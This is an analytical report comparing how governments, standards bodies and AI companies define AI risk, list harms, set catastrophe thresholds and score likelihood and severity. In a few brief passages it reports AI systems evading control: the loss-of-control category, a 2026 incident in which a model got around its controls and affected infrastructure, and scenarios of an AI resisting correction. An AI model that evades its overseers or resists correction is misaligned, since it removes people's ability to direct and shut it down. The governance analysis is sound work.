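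Expected harm depends on the number of hospitals considered, even when everyone agrees on the probability. A health ministry responsible for 1,000 hospitals like this one would expect 20 break-ins a year instead of 10, and two serious injuries instead of one, while the manager of a single hospital might never see a break-in or an injury. The EU AI Act includes scale in its definition of systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the Union market and be able to spread widely "across the value chain". A break-in at one hospital would be unlikely to qualify, but the same weakness in thousands of hospitals might. The definition also includes "actual" negative effects, so harm that has already begun can count. The toolkit's phrase "potential future event" seems to exclude such harm.

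### Whether likelihood is part of the definition

Guide 51, the AI Act, NIST and OPSS all include likelihood or probability in their definitions of risk. ISO 31000 puts it in a note instead, and lets assessors determine it objectively or subjectively. Annex B and the toolkit leave it out of their definitions.

Taken literally, Annex B's definition does not distinguish between the hospital's risk before and after the model's release, because the hospital is in a situation involving exposure to detrimental impacts whether the likelihood is 1% or 2%. Annex B does use likelihood elsewhere, but both figures fall under "remote chance" on its verbal scale and get the lowest likelihood score in the toolkit. An assessment can therefore miss a doubling of likelihood either because the definition leaves likelihood out or because the scale is too coarse.

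Leaving likelihood out helps with new kinds of attack. Nobody has good data on them, so an assessor who must supply a probability may make one up or drop the risk from the list. NIST warns that failing to measure a risk properly does not mean that the risk is either high or low. Still, without some idea of likelihood, the hospital cannot decide whether hackers or faulty patches deserve more of its attention.

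| Framework | What an assessor would record for the hospital |
|---|---|
| ISO 31000 | Expected loss up by £40,000 a year, expected saving of £60,000, and more danger to patients if their safety is an objective |
| Guide 51 | Chance of serious injury up from 0.1% to 0.2% a year |
| EU AI Act | The same increase, and probably the loss of privacy as well |
| NIST framework | Higher risk to patients, the hospital and others, with the saving listed separately |
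| Annex B | Exposure both before and after, so no change under the definition alone |
| UK government toolkit | The same possible event, with the same likelihood score |

### Company safety frameworks

Companies that develop frontier models tend to leave the definition of risk implicit in their safety frameworks, according to a 2025 comparison by Ziosi and colleagues that covered Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. OpenAI refers explicitly to marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to some baseline, and Microsoft seems to rely on the same idea. The comparison covers versions from 2025, so the companies' current frameworks may differ.

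Some of the companies state conditions a risk must meet before they will consider it, but these conditions don't specify what the company would then estimate. OpenAI required a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Meta's conditions were similar, except that the outcome had to be catastrophic and the risk did not have to be measurable.

In the hospital example, hackers could break in before the model existed, so the case doesn't count as "net new" risk if the term means a harm that was impossible before. If the term also includes a large increase in an existing danger, the case may count, though assessors might still decide that an attack on one hospital isn't severe enough. And if a company announces that its model's risk is acceptable, outsiders can't tell whether the company has already deducted the benefits to defenders. Ziosi and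 colleagues recommend that future standards for frontier AI define risk and, where they use marginal risk, specify the baseline.

### How far the definitions converge in practice

These differences may be mostly a matter of wording, as there is decent evidence that assessors consider likelihood and severity whichever definition they start from. The British toolkit leaves likelihood out of its definition, then tells departments to multiply a likelihood score by an impact score. The security association ASIS quotes the 2026 International AI Safety Report on the need to understand the "mechanisms, severity, and likelihood" of risks. ERA's *Risk*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency on the transport of dangerous goods, defines risk by the frequency and severity of harm. It then cites ISO's "effect of uncertainty" and, pointing to ISO's note about consequences and likelihood, calls that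 "a similar expression".

The reply works well for likelihood but is weaker on gains. The railway agency's entry for safety culture, also titled *Risk*, adopts the "effect of uncertainty" and notes that an effect may be positive or negative. The agency therefore has one definition that includes gains and another that doesn't. ISO and the IEC have long treated safety separately. BSI's *PD ISO/IEC Guide 73:2002* (2002), the British edition of their old risk vocabulary, gave generic definitions for risk management but referred readers to Guide 51 for safety.

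Organizations that use the same formula can also differ over whose losses they count. The developer and the hospital could both multiply a 2% likelihood by severity and get different results, because the developer measures severity by the cost of a lawsuit and the hospital measures it by the injury to a patient.

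## Which harms are listed, and what counts as catastrophic

The official lists of AI harms all cover weapons, hacking and manipulation in some form, but they differ on loss of control, bias and jobs. Authorities also use words such as "systemic" and "catastrophic" to mean very different things. An incident that killed 60 people could count as catastrophic under Californian law but would fall far short of the thresholds some AI companies have set for themselves.

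### Five lists and how they sort harms

The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* sorts future risks into eight categories, mostly by how the harm comes about. AI may give malicious people new capabilities, or well-meaning people may misapply it. A model may do its intended job badly, interact with other AI systems in ways nobody intended, or have effects through society, politics and the economy. People may lose control of an autonomous model, or come to rely on AI so heavily that they can't go back. The last category is that public concern may limit AI's benefits.

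NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the companion profile for generative AI, lists twelve risks. Some concern what a model produces: information about weapons, confident false statements ("confabulation"), dangerous or hateful content, obscene or abusive content, and material that infringes intellectual property. Others concern privacy, the environment, bias, the reliability of public information, computer security, and components from poorly vetted suppliers. The twelfth, "human-AI configuration", includes overreliance and emotional attachment. The risks overlap because NIST names some after the outcome, some after the thing affected, and some after the source.

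The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) has a long list and a short one. Companies that sign it start from five broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples range from major accidents to discrimination and the welfare of animals. Each company must then work out which of these are systemic risks. Four risks count as systemic from the start:

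- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Commentators often mention only these four, but a signatory that considered nothing else would not be following the Code.

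The International AI Safety Report sorts risks into three groups by cause. Its 2026 edition puts crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons under malicious use. Unreliable models and loss of control come under malfunctions. The third group, systemic risks, covers effects on jobs and on people's autonomy.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 divides risks into three groups: those inherent in models and data, those from applying them, and "derivative" risks, which are knock-on effects on society such as lost jobs. A third version came out on 14 September 2026. According to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by a mostly Chinese group of experts, the new version uses the same three groups and adds a framework for managing the risks of AI agents.

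Suppose a hospital chatbot gives a nurse the wrong dose for a patient, and the nurse doesn't check it. NIST would classify this as both confabulation and a problem of human-AI configuration. The International AI Safety Report would classify it as a malfunction, and it fits none of the EU's four specified risks. If each authority counted incidents by category, NIST could count this mistake twice and the EU could leave it out.

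### Where the lists agree

In the table, "yes" means a list has a category for the harm or names it within one, and "implied" means a broader category would include it. The EU column covers only the four specified risks.

| Harm | Annex A | NIST profile | EU Code's four risks | International AI Safety Report, 2026 | China's framework 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | Implied | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
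| Cyberattacks | Implied | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation or disinformation | Implied | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Errors and unreliable output | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Overreliance on AI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Loss of privacy | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Lost jobs | Implied | No | No | Yes | Yes |
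| Benefits lost through public concern | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The three harms on all five lists mostly involve people who want to do damage. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), adds loss of control and calls the result "the four risks nobody disputes". The EU lists the same four. But the piece also describes loss of control as the most debated of them, and NIST's profile leaves it out.

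Companies agree on a slightly different set. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, surveyed its members' safety frameworks in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) and found an emerging consensus on three areas: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. The consensus did not include manipulation. The Forum considers such frameworks most useful for harms that are severe and credible, that happen quickly or can't be reversed, and that the new model makes more likely. Bias and job losses usually build up slowly, so they would rarely qualify, though many developers have other policies for less extreme risks.

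NIST omits loss of control because its profile covers only risks with existing evidence, not speculative ones from more advanced future systems. It didn't apply this rule very consistently, since the profile includes biological weapons even though NIST cites research that the models of the time gave minimal help beyond an ordinary search engine. There is also more evidence about loss of control now. The World Internet Conference report cites an incident that OpenAI disclosed in August 2026, in which a model got around its controls and affected real infrastructure. The incident was far from a catastrophe, but under NIST's rule, loss of control now seems to belong on the list.

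An authority may address a harm elsewhere even if its short list omits it. The Code of Practice names discrimination among the examples that companies must draw on, and the AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. The first edition of the International AI Safety Report, from January 2025, had sections on bias and privacy, but the second concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. American entries may change for political reasons. The White House ordered deletions from NIST's main framework, and if NIST extends them to the profile, the entries on bias and public information could shrink or disappear.

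Job losses are difficult to list because they seldom come from one event or one model. The World Internet Conference report cites a Bank of Korea study that found 285,000 fewer people aged 15 to 29 in work in June 2026 than four years earlier. Industries with high exposure to AI accounted for 268,000 of the lost jobs, but the study could not separate the effect of AI from other causes, such as changes in hiring. A developer that included job losses in its assessment of a new model would struggle to estimate what share of them the model caused.

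### Studies that map many lists

Several research groups have tried to combine the many lists into one. The MIT AI Risk Repository holds 1,725 entries from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks, according to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026). Researchers classify the entries both by the source of the risk and by its consequences. The classification by consequences has 24 subdomains, with an average of about 72 entries each. Many entries describe the same danger in different words, so the repository covers fewer than 1,725 distinct risks.

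The repository's smaller first edition, which Peter Slattery and colleagues published in 2024, shows how incomplete individual lists are. It drew on 43 frameworks and had 23 subdomains. The average framework mentioned about a third of the subdomains, and the broadest mentioned about 70%. An assessor who works from a single list will therefore probably miss something that others consider important. The omission may be sensible, since lists for chemical plants and chatbots should differ, but the assessor should know about it.

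A related MIT project, described in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), scored more than 1,000 laws and policies in the AGORA database from 1 to 3 on how fully they cover each of the 24 subdomains. A document that never mentions a harm gets 1. Good coverage requires clear, specific references and at least several sentences of description. The scores don't measure legal protection. AGORA typically excludes general laws that also apply to AI, so a harm could score poorly even if ordinary criminal law already forbids it.

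*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) is the most detailed comparison of governments. It covers eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China, as well as 16 company policies. The researchers read the policies line by line and extracted the risks by hand, because language models might invent entries. They then grouped the risks into 314 detailed categories, which they combined into 45 broader ones, then 16, then 4.

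Of 45 risk categories, the paper found 23 in European rules, 20 in the American executive order of 2023 and 23 in Chinese rules. It reports that all three jurisdictions share seven categories but then names ten, including automated decision-making, discrimination and privacy violations. Whichever number is right, the overlap is less than a quarter of the 45. The European figure includes risks that appear only in recitals, which explain a law's aims but are not binding. Only seven of the 23 European categories carry mandatory requirements under the AI Act.

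Some of these differences have already changed. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* listed worker displacement as a uniquely American category and disruption of social order as a uniquely Chinese one. The American executive order is no longer in force, and China's framework now covers jobs. The study also left out company safety frameworks because its purpose was to compare the uses that companies and governments prohibit. This makes it better evidence about prohibited uses of chatbots than about catastrophic risks.

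The World Internet Conference's November 2026 report is more of a qualitative comparison. It covers UN, European, American and Chinese frameworks along with the MIT repository, the International AI Safety Report and company policies. The writers conclude that these complement one another, and then propose five groups of their own, based on impact:

- misuse and crime
- the integrity of information
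- critical systems
- effects on thinking and social structure
- catastrophic and existential risks

The first four groups describe what goes wrong, while the fifth depends largely on how severe the harm is. A cyberattack that shut down a country's power grid for months could belong to the first, third and fifth. The World Internet Conference report notes that one incident often involves several groups. That overlap is reasonable for a discussion, but adding up the incidents in each group would count some of them more than once.

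### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

In EU law, a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced general-purpose models and able to spread widely, but the harm can still start with very few people. The Code of Practice lists, as a typical feature of such risks, that a small number of actors could cause disproportionate damage.

In the International AI Safety Report, systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI across society. They can arise even if every model works as its developer intended and nobody means any harm. For example, translators might lose their jobs because thousands of companies each sensibly decided to buy a cheap translation service.

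The EU specifies four systemic risks: weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. The International AI Safety Report classifies the first three as malicious use and loss of control as a malfunction, and uses "systemic risks" for other harms. Job losses are one of its main systemic risks, but they may not qualify under EU law, which requires a systemic risk to be specific to the most advanced models, because older and weaker models can also replace workers such as translators.

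NIST adds to the confusion over "systemic risks" in a footnote, which suggests regrouping its twelve risks along the lines of an interim version of the international report. There, the term means ecosystem or societal risks, with privacy, the environment and intellectual property as examples. Bankers use the term for a risk that could bring down many institutions together, for instance because they all depend on the same AI supplier.

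These differences can mislead people who compare documents by keyword. If a company sold a small model that only answers customers' calls, and the model replaced 200,000 workers, the company could correctly say that it poses no systemic risk under the AI Act. An economist using the term in a different sense could also be right that the model contributes to a systemic risk.

### Numbers for the worst outcomes

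California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) uses numerical thresholds to define "catastrophic risk". According to a California Assembly analysis of the bill, the term means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Serious injuries count as much as deaths, so an incident with 51 serious injuries and no deaths would meet the casualty threshold.

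The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. According to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the definition excludes risks from publicly accessible information, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

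New York now has the same definition as California. The version of the RAISE Act that the state's legislature passed in June 2025 used "critical harm" instead, which the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* describes as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damages. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the bill with nearly the exact wording of California's law. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*, and enforcement begins on 1 January 2027. The match is useful for companies, but because New York copied California, it is not independent evidence that 50 is the right number. An earlier draft of California's law used "more than 100", according to another California Assembly analysis.

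Companies have set much higher thresholds. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 used similar figures for "severe harm" but counted grave injuries as well as deaths. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers have no standard figure. It describes catastrophic potential as severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars.

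The Forum compares these figures with government practice outside AI. Britain's National Risk Register calls an event catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. FEMA, the American emergency agency, sets no number and refers to "extraordinary levels of mass casualties, damage, or disruption".

Annex A covers a much worse harm, "existential risk", which it defines as a risk of human extinction or societal collapse. It gives three ways this might happen: an AI system pursues its goals against human interests and resists correction, one company's model comes to control many key systems and then fails, or people become irreversibly dependent on systems they don't understand. According to the paper, there isn't enough evidence to rule this out, though many experts consider it very unlikely. Annex A also uses the word "catastrophic", but gives no minimum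 number of deaths for it.

### An incident with 60 deaths

Suppose a terrorist group makes a nerve agent with expert-level help from a frontier model and releases it in a railway station. Sixty people die, nobody else suffers a serious injury, and the damage comes to $400 million. The table compares these figures with each definition.

| Definition | People | Damage | Does the incident reach it? |
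|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | Yes, by deaths |
| Earlier draft of SB 53 | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | No |
| RAISE Act as first passed | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries | At least $1 billion | No |
| UK National Risk Register | More than 1,000 deaths | Tens of billions of pounds | No |
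| Anthropic's first policy | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No |
| OpenAI's framework of 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No |
| Annex A, "existential risk" | Human extinction or societal collapse | No figure | No |

The EU has no such threshold for systemic risk. Chemical attacks are one of its four specified risks, so a provider would have had to consider this kind of attack before release, whatever the likely number of deaths. After the attack, a company that had signed the Code of Practice would have to report it within ten days of learning that its model was involved, even if only one person had died. If the model had instead contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the company would have two days.

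The Californian result depends heavily on what the model did. If the same 60 people died because human hackers shut down a hospital network, using a model for advice but directing every step themselves, the risk would probably fall outside the definition. The clause on cyberattacks covers only those without meaningful human oversight. If a medical chatbot gave fatal advice to 60 patients in different towns over a year, the deaths would not come from a single incident, and bad medical advice isn't on the list of conduct. Two of the three cases are therefore probably not catastrophic risks under the act, although all three exceed its threshold for deaths.

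Definitions also differ on how closely the model must be connected to the harm. Anthropic's first policy required that a model directly cause the devastation, and that the devastation would not have happened without it. California requires only that the model contribute materially. If the terrorists had used two companies' models, and either would have been enough, each company could argue under Anthropic's old wording that the attack would have happened without its model. Under California's wording, both models may well have contributed materially.

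The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) raises a similar objection in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, pointing out that several models could together cause a catastrophe that none would cause alone. She also argues that Anthropic didn't rigorously justify its numbers, and that a company could choose a high threshold to avoid strict rules. Her last point seems right in principle, but a high threshold doesn't prove bad faith. Anthropic was deciding when to hold back a model, which is a more drastic step than the assessments and reports that California requires.

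None of the numerical definitions combines deaths with damage. An incident with 45 deaths and $900 million in damage would fall below both of California's limits, although most people would probably consider it worse than one with 51 serious injuries and no damage. The definitions also weigh lives against money differently. Dividing California's damage limit by its casualty limit gives about $20 million for each person killed or seriously injured. Anthropic's definition gives about $100 million for each death, if "thousands" means 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means 200 billion. These ratios are crude, but they suggest that nobody derived the limits from a common view of how to compare casualties with damage.

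California's definition also requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material", but doesn't say how probable it must be. A developer could foresee a one-in-ten chance of 60 deaths or a one-in-a-million chance, and the threshold of 50 people doesn't help determine which is material.

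## Scoring likelihood and severity

An assessor needs a scale for likelihood as well as severity to distinguish a one-in-ten chance of 60 deaths from a one-in-a-million chance. NIST leaves the choice of scale to each organisation. The British government has at least three scales for likelihood, and the same word means quite different probabilities on each. Chinese guidance grades risk mainly by how people use a system. Some researchers want to estimate the probabilities step by step instead, as nuclear engineers do.

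### NIST's four functions

Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to draft discharge letters for patients. Under "govern", managers decide who is responsible for the chatbot's risks and how much risk the hospital will tolerate. Under "map", staff write down what the chatbot is for, who will use it and what could go wrong, such as a letter with the wrong dose. NIST asks them to record the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, including beneficial ones, but gives no units for either.

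Under "measure", staff choose tests, starting with the most significant risks. They might have the chatbot draft 500 letters and find a wrong dose in five of them, an error rate of 1%. They also record any risks they cannot or will not measure. Under "manage", the hospital decides whether to go ahead and which risks to address first, based on their impact, their likelihood and the available resources. It might then have a pharmacist check every dose.

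If this hospital sends 40,000 letters a year, it can expect 400 wrong doses without the pharmacist, and might call the likelihood "high". A small clinic with the same error rate might call it "low". Both would be following the framework, and a regulator who saw only the two ratings wouldn't know that the error rates were the same.

NIST explains in the framework why AI risks are hard to measure. Experts haven't agreed on reliable methods, and laboratory results can differ from those in real use. An organisation that buys a model may not know how the developer measured its risks. NIST also warns that people can game metrics or oversimplify them. These are good reasons not to impose a single formula on organisations as different as banks and hospitals, but weaker reasons not to offer an optional scale, because an organisation with poor data still has to rank its risks under the "manage" function.

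In 2025 the White House ordered a revision of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which is still in progress according to the framework's web edition. The revision will probably not add a scale, because the instructions did not concern scoring. NIST is also planning a profile for operators of critical infrastructure, and published a concept note for it in April 2026.

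Other NIST guidance puts more emphasis on numbers. In October 2026 the agency published a draft on technology risks of all kinds, including those from "super intelligence". NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) says the draft's approach lets organisations quantify risks in "financial, mission, and reputational terms", so that executives can compare them with other business risks. The draft, *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), recommends combining each unit's risk register, its running list of risks, into one profile for the whole enterprise. A company could then compare an AI risk with the risk of a fire or a strike, but its figures wouldn't be comparable with another company's, because each would be measuring damage to its own finances, mission and reputation.

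American regulators that need to rank risks can write their own method. The OCC's framework for bank examiners, for example, includes an illustrative method for sorting banks' uses of AI into risk tiers.

### The British toolkit's five-point scales

The UK government's toolkit of September 2026 tells public bodies to score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for impact, then multiply the two scores. The table shows the likelihood bands and two of the impact measures.

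| Score | Likelihood | Impact | Financial loss | Downtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rare, below 5% | Negligible | Below £10,000 | Under 1 hour |
| 2 | Unlikely, 5–20% | Minor | £10,000–£50,000 | 1–4 hours |
| 3 | Possible, 20–50% | Moderate | £50,000–£200,000 | 4–8 hours |
| 4 | Likely, 50–80% | Major | £200,000–£1 million | 8–24 hours |
| 5 | Almost certain, above 80% | Catastrophic | Above £1 million | Over 24 hours |

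Suppose a team estimates a 10% chance that its chatbot will fail for six hours, which gives a likelihood score of 2. The downtime scores 3 for impact, and the £5,000 cost scores 1. The toolkit lets the team use either the highest impact score or a weighted average. The risk score is 2 × 3 = 6 with the highest impact score, or 2 × 2 = 4 with equal weights. The team then compares the risk with the department's risk appetite.

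The team can estimate likelihood from past data, tests of the model, expert judgement and trials with users. The toolkit warns that historical data on AI is scarce. It also gives no time period for the percentages. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year, so one team could rate a failure "unlikely" and another could rate the same failure "rare".

The impact scale is better suited to an office than to frontier AI. "Catastrophic" begins at £1 million, whereas the National Risk Register uses the word only for impacts of tens of billions of pounds, at least ten thousand times as much. The scoring table covers staff turnover, complaints and media coverage but not deaths or injuries, even though safety is one of the toolkit's risk categories. So a team that foresees a death must consult experts and choose a sensible score.

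### Probability words and the National Risk Register

Annex B, the UK government's 2023 paper on generative AI, uses the "probability yardstick" of British intelligence analysts, which assigns a numerical range to each phrase describing likelihood. The paper calls it "unlikely" (25–35%) that generative AI would fully automate computer hacking by 2025, and "highly unlikely" (10–20%) that open-source models would be more capable than the leading commercial ones by then. Because the phrases have numerical ranges, readers can check the forecasts afterwards.

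The yardstick has gaps between its ranges, such as 20–25% and 35–40%, which together cover 30% of the scale. An analyst who believes that the chance is 22% has no phrase for it. Annex B has no matching scale for severity. It ranks digital risks as having the highest impact and describes the total risk as "significant", so an assessor could not calculate an expected loss from it. Some of its statements are about changes in risk. For example, the statement that physical risks "will likely rise" gives the chance of an increase, but not the old or new level of risk.

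The National Risk Register, which covers emergencies such as floods and pandemics, uses a third scale. It scores likelihood from 1 to 5, with boundaries between scores at 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 25%. In the 2023 edition, these percentages were the chance of a reasonable worst case occurring within five years for accidents and natural hazards, and within two years for malicious acts. That edition listed AI as a long-term "chronic" risk and did not score it, but an AI-enabled cyberattack could still appear as a cyberattack.

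The table compares the three scales, assuming that each assessor is considering the same event over the same period.

| Probability | Toolkit | Annex B | National Risk Register |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Rare (1) | Remote chance | 1 |
| 3% | Rare (1) | Remote chance | 3 |
| 15% | Unlikely (2) | Highly unlikely | 4 |
| 22% | Possible (3) | No phrase | 4 |
| 30% | Possible (3) | Unlikely | 5 |
| 60% | Likely (4) | Likely or probable | 5 |
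| 85% | Almost certain (5) | Highly likely | 5 |
| 97% | Almost certain (5) | Almost certain | 5 |

"Unlikely" means 5–20% in the toolkit and 25–35% in Annex B, so the two ranges don't overlap. The toolkit also describes its lowest band, below 5%, as "highly unlikely", which means 10–20% in Annex B. An official who copied "highly unlikely" from Annex B into the toolkit's workbook would reduce the probability by more than half.

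The Register distinguishes much more finely between rare events. It separates a 0.1% chance from a 3% chance, which get the same rating on both other scales, but gives everything above 25% the top score. That makes sense for national disasters, because few have a 60% chance of happening in the next few years. It wouldn't help a project manager choose between a 30% and an 80% chance of delay.

### Scenarios without probabilities

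For the longer term, the British government has used scenarios instead of probabilities. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), also known as Annex C, from the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), describes five possible futures and stresses that they "are not predictions". It scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", highly capable open-source models lead to misuse and accidents, and the scenario scores 5 on capability and access and 1 on safety. In "AI Disappoints", progress slows, and the scenario scores 1 on capability and 4 on safety.

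These numbers look like the toolkit's scores, but they describe a possible world without estimating how likely it is. A 5 for safety is good, while a 5 for capability may be good or bad. The selection of scenarios doesn't indicate likelihood either, because GO-Science wanted difficult cases for testing policies and so left out largely benign futures and any new government policy.

A minister could use the scenarios to test a plan to license a few large AI companies. The plan might work in "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", where access scores 1, but it would probably fail in "AI 'Wild West'", where many groups run their own systems. This would show the minister that the plan is fragile, but deciding whether it is worth the money would also require some idea of how likely each future is.

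### China's five grades

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 has five grades of risk, from low to extremely severe. Assessors consider a system's setting, how intelligent it is, and how widely people use it. A simple chatbot in one shop would get a low grade, while an advanced model that helped run power grids across the country would get a high one.

None of the three factors is a probability. The setting mostly affects how bad a failure would be. Wide use can make harm more frequent as well as more widespread, and a more intelligent system may be more dangerous or more reliable. Two power grid operators could therefore get the same grade even if one had made failure a hundred times less likely. The grades help decide which systems need the most scrutiny, but a British assessor could not convert them into likelihood and impact scores.

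### What goes wrong when scores are multiplied

The toolkit's scores only rank losses. An impact of 4 is not twice as bad as an impact of 2, so multiplying scores can put two risks in the wrong order.

Suppose a department faces a 4% chance of a data breach with an impact of 5, and a 55% chance of a billing error with an impact of 2. The breach scores 1 × 5 = 5 and the billing error scores 4 × 2 = 8, so the department deals with the billing error first. Now suppose the error would cost £30,000 and the breach a thousand times as much, £30 million. The expected losses are

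breach: 0.04 × £30,000,000 = £1,200,000

billing error: 0.55 × £30,000 = £16,500

The breach has about 73 times the expected loss of the billing error, but a lower score. For these two probabilities, the toolkit's order is wrong whatever the losses are within their bands. Even a breach costing £1 million, the bottom of the top band, has an expected loss of £40,000, compared with £27,500 for a billing error costing £50,000, the top of its band.

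The bands at the ends of the scales make this worse, because the lowest likelihood band has no floor and the highest impact band has no ceiling. A 4% chance of losing £1 billion and a 90% chance of losing £5,000 both score 5, although the expected loss from the first is nearly 9,000 times larger. Most of the catastrophes that people fear from frontier AI would fall in the same corner of the matrix as the £1 billion loss, with a likelihood of 1 and an impact of 5.

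Scores also depend on how finely a team divides its list of risks. A breach with a 16% chance scores 2 × 5 = 10. A more careful team might list four separate causes of the breach, each with a 4% chance and a score of only 1 × 5 = 5. If the department looked only at risks scoring 8 or more, it would miss the breach on the more careful team's list.

In 2008, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed mathematically that such matrices can rate smaller risks above larger ones and lead to worse decisions than chance when the severe risks are also the rare ones. That pattern fits frontier AI better than it fits most fields.

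The National Risk Register's bands avoid much of the problem. Its limits for likelihood rise fivefold at each step, as do its limits for deaths (8, 40, 200 and 1,000). One step up in likelihood therefore roughly cancels one step down in deaths, so an assessor can add the two scores. The Register only plots risks on a grid, but the table uses invented cases to compare adding the scores with multiplying them.

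| Likelihood (score) | Deaths (score) | Expected deaths | Scores added | Scores multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (1) | 2,000 (5) | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.5% (2) | 500 (4) | 2.5 | 6 | 8 |
| 3% (3) | 100 (3) | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 10% (4) | 20 (2) | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 50% (5) | 4 (1) | 2 | 6 | 5 |

The five cases have almost the same number of expected deaths. Adding the likelihood and severity scores rates all five equally, while multiplying them puts the rarest and deadliest case at the bottom, tied with the most common and mildest.

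### The case for coarse scales

People who use matrices can fairly reply that nobody has the numbers for a proper calculation. A department has no good way to decide whether the chance of a new kind of AI failure is 3% or 4%, so an exact figure would look more scientific without being more accurate. Some harms, such as a loss of public trust, have no obvious unit. With a matrix, a team at least has to write down its judgement, so others can challenge it. The EU's Code of Practice also accepts matrices, whether they use words or numbers.

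The errors are also smaller for the projects the toolkit is meant for. A 10% chance of losing £500,000 and a 60% chance of losing £30,000 both score 8. Their expected losses are £50,000 and £18,000, less than a threefold difference, so a team that treated them as equally urgent would do little damage.

This is a good defence of coarse bands, but it doesn't justify multiplying them. A team can keep five words for likelihood and five for impact, and look up each combination in a table that puts unlikely catastrophes near the top. It can also use bands that rise by a constant factor, as the Register does. Neither option needs better data than the toolkit's method. For frontier AI, I expect the choice of bands to matter more than the choice between words and numbers, because scales that stop at "below 5%" and "above £1 million" can't separate the risks that matter most.

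### Probabilistic risk assessment

Probabilistic risk assessment breaks an accident into steps, estimates the chance of each, and combines the estimates. Its two main tools are event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts from something that goes wrong, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of these tools for a complex engineered system. Aviation safety requirements now include similar analysis, and under some of them the chance of catastrophic failure must be below one in a billion per flight hour.

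*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that NIST's framework and the ISO standards for AI focus on organisational processes and don't quantify risk. It presents its method as a way to carry out NIST's "map" and "measure" functions.

Assessors begin by setting a time period and listing the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to tools and data, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they ask what harm would become possible if it were as strong as it plausibly could be while the others stayed the same. They consider harm from competence, such as planning a cyberattack well, and from incompetence, such as missing an obvious danger.

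They then write each harm as a chain of events and estimate its likelihood. A simplified chain for misuse is

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

In an invented example, there is a 20% chance that a model can help someone poison a town's water supply, a 5% chance that someone then tries within the year, and a 1% chance that the attempt succeeds. The chance of a successful poisoning is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the answer could be anywhere from about 1 in 270,000 to 1 in 370.

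Wisakanto and colleagues use wide bands because of that uncertainty. Their nine likelihood levels run from more than 1 in 10 to less than 1 in a trillion, and their six severity levels run from marginal harm to global catastrophe. Assessors look up each pair of levels in a table that gives a risk level from 0 to 9, instead of multiplying ranks. Unlike the toolkit's bands, these can separate a 1-in-1,000 risk from a 1-in-a-million risk.

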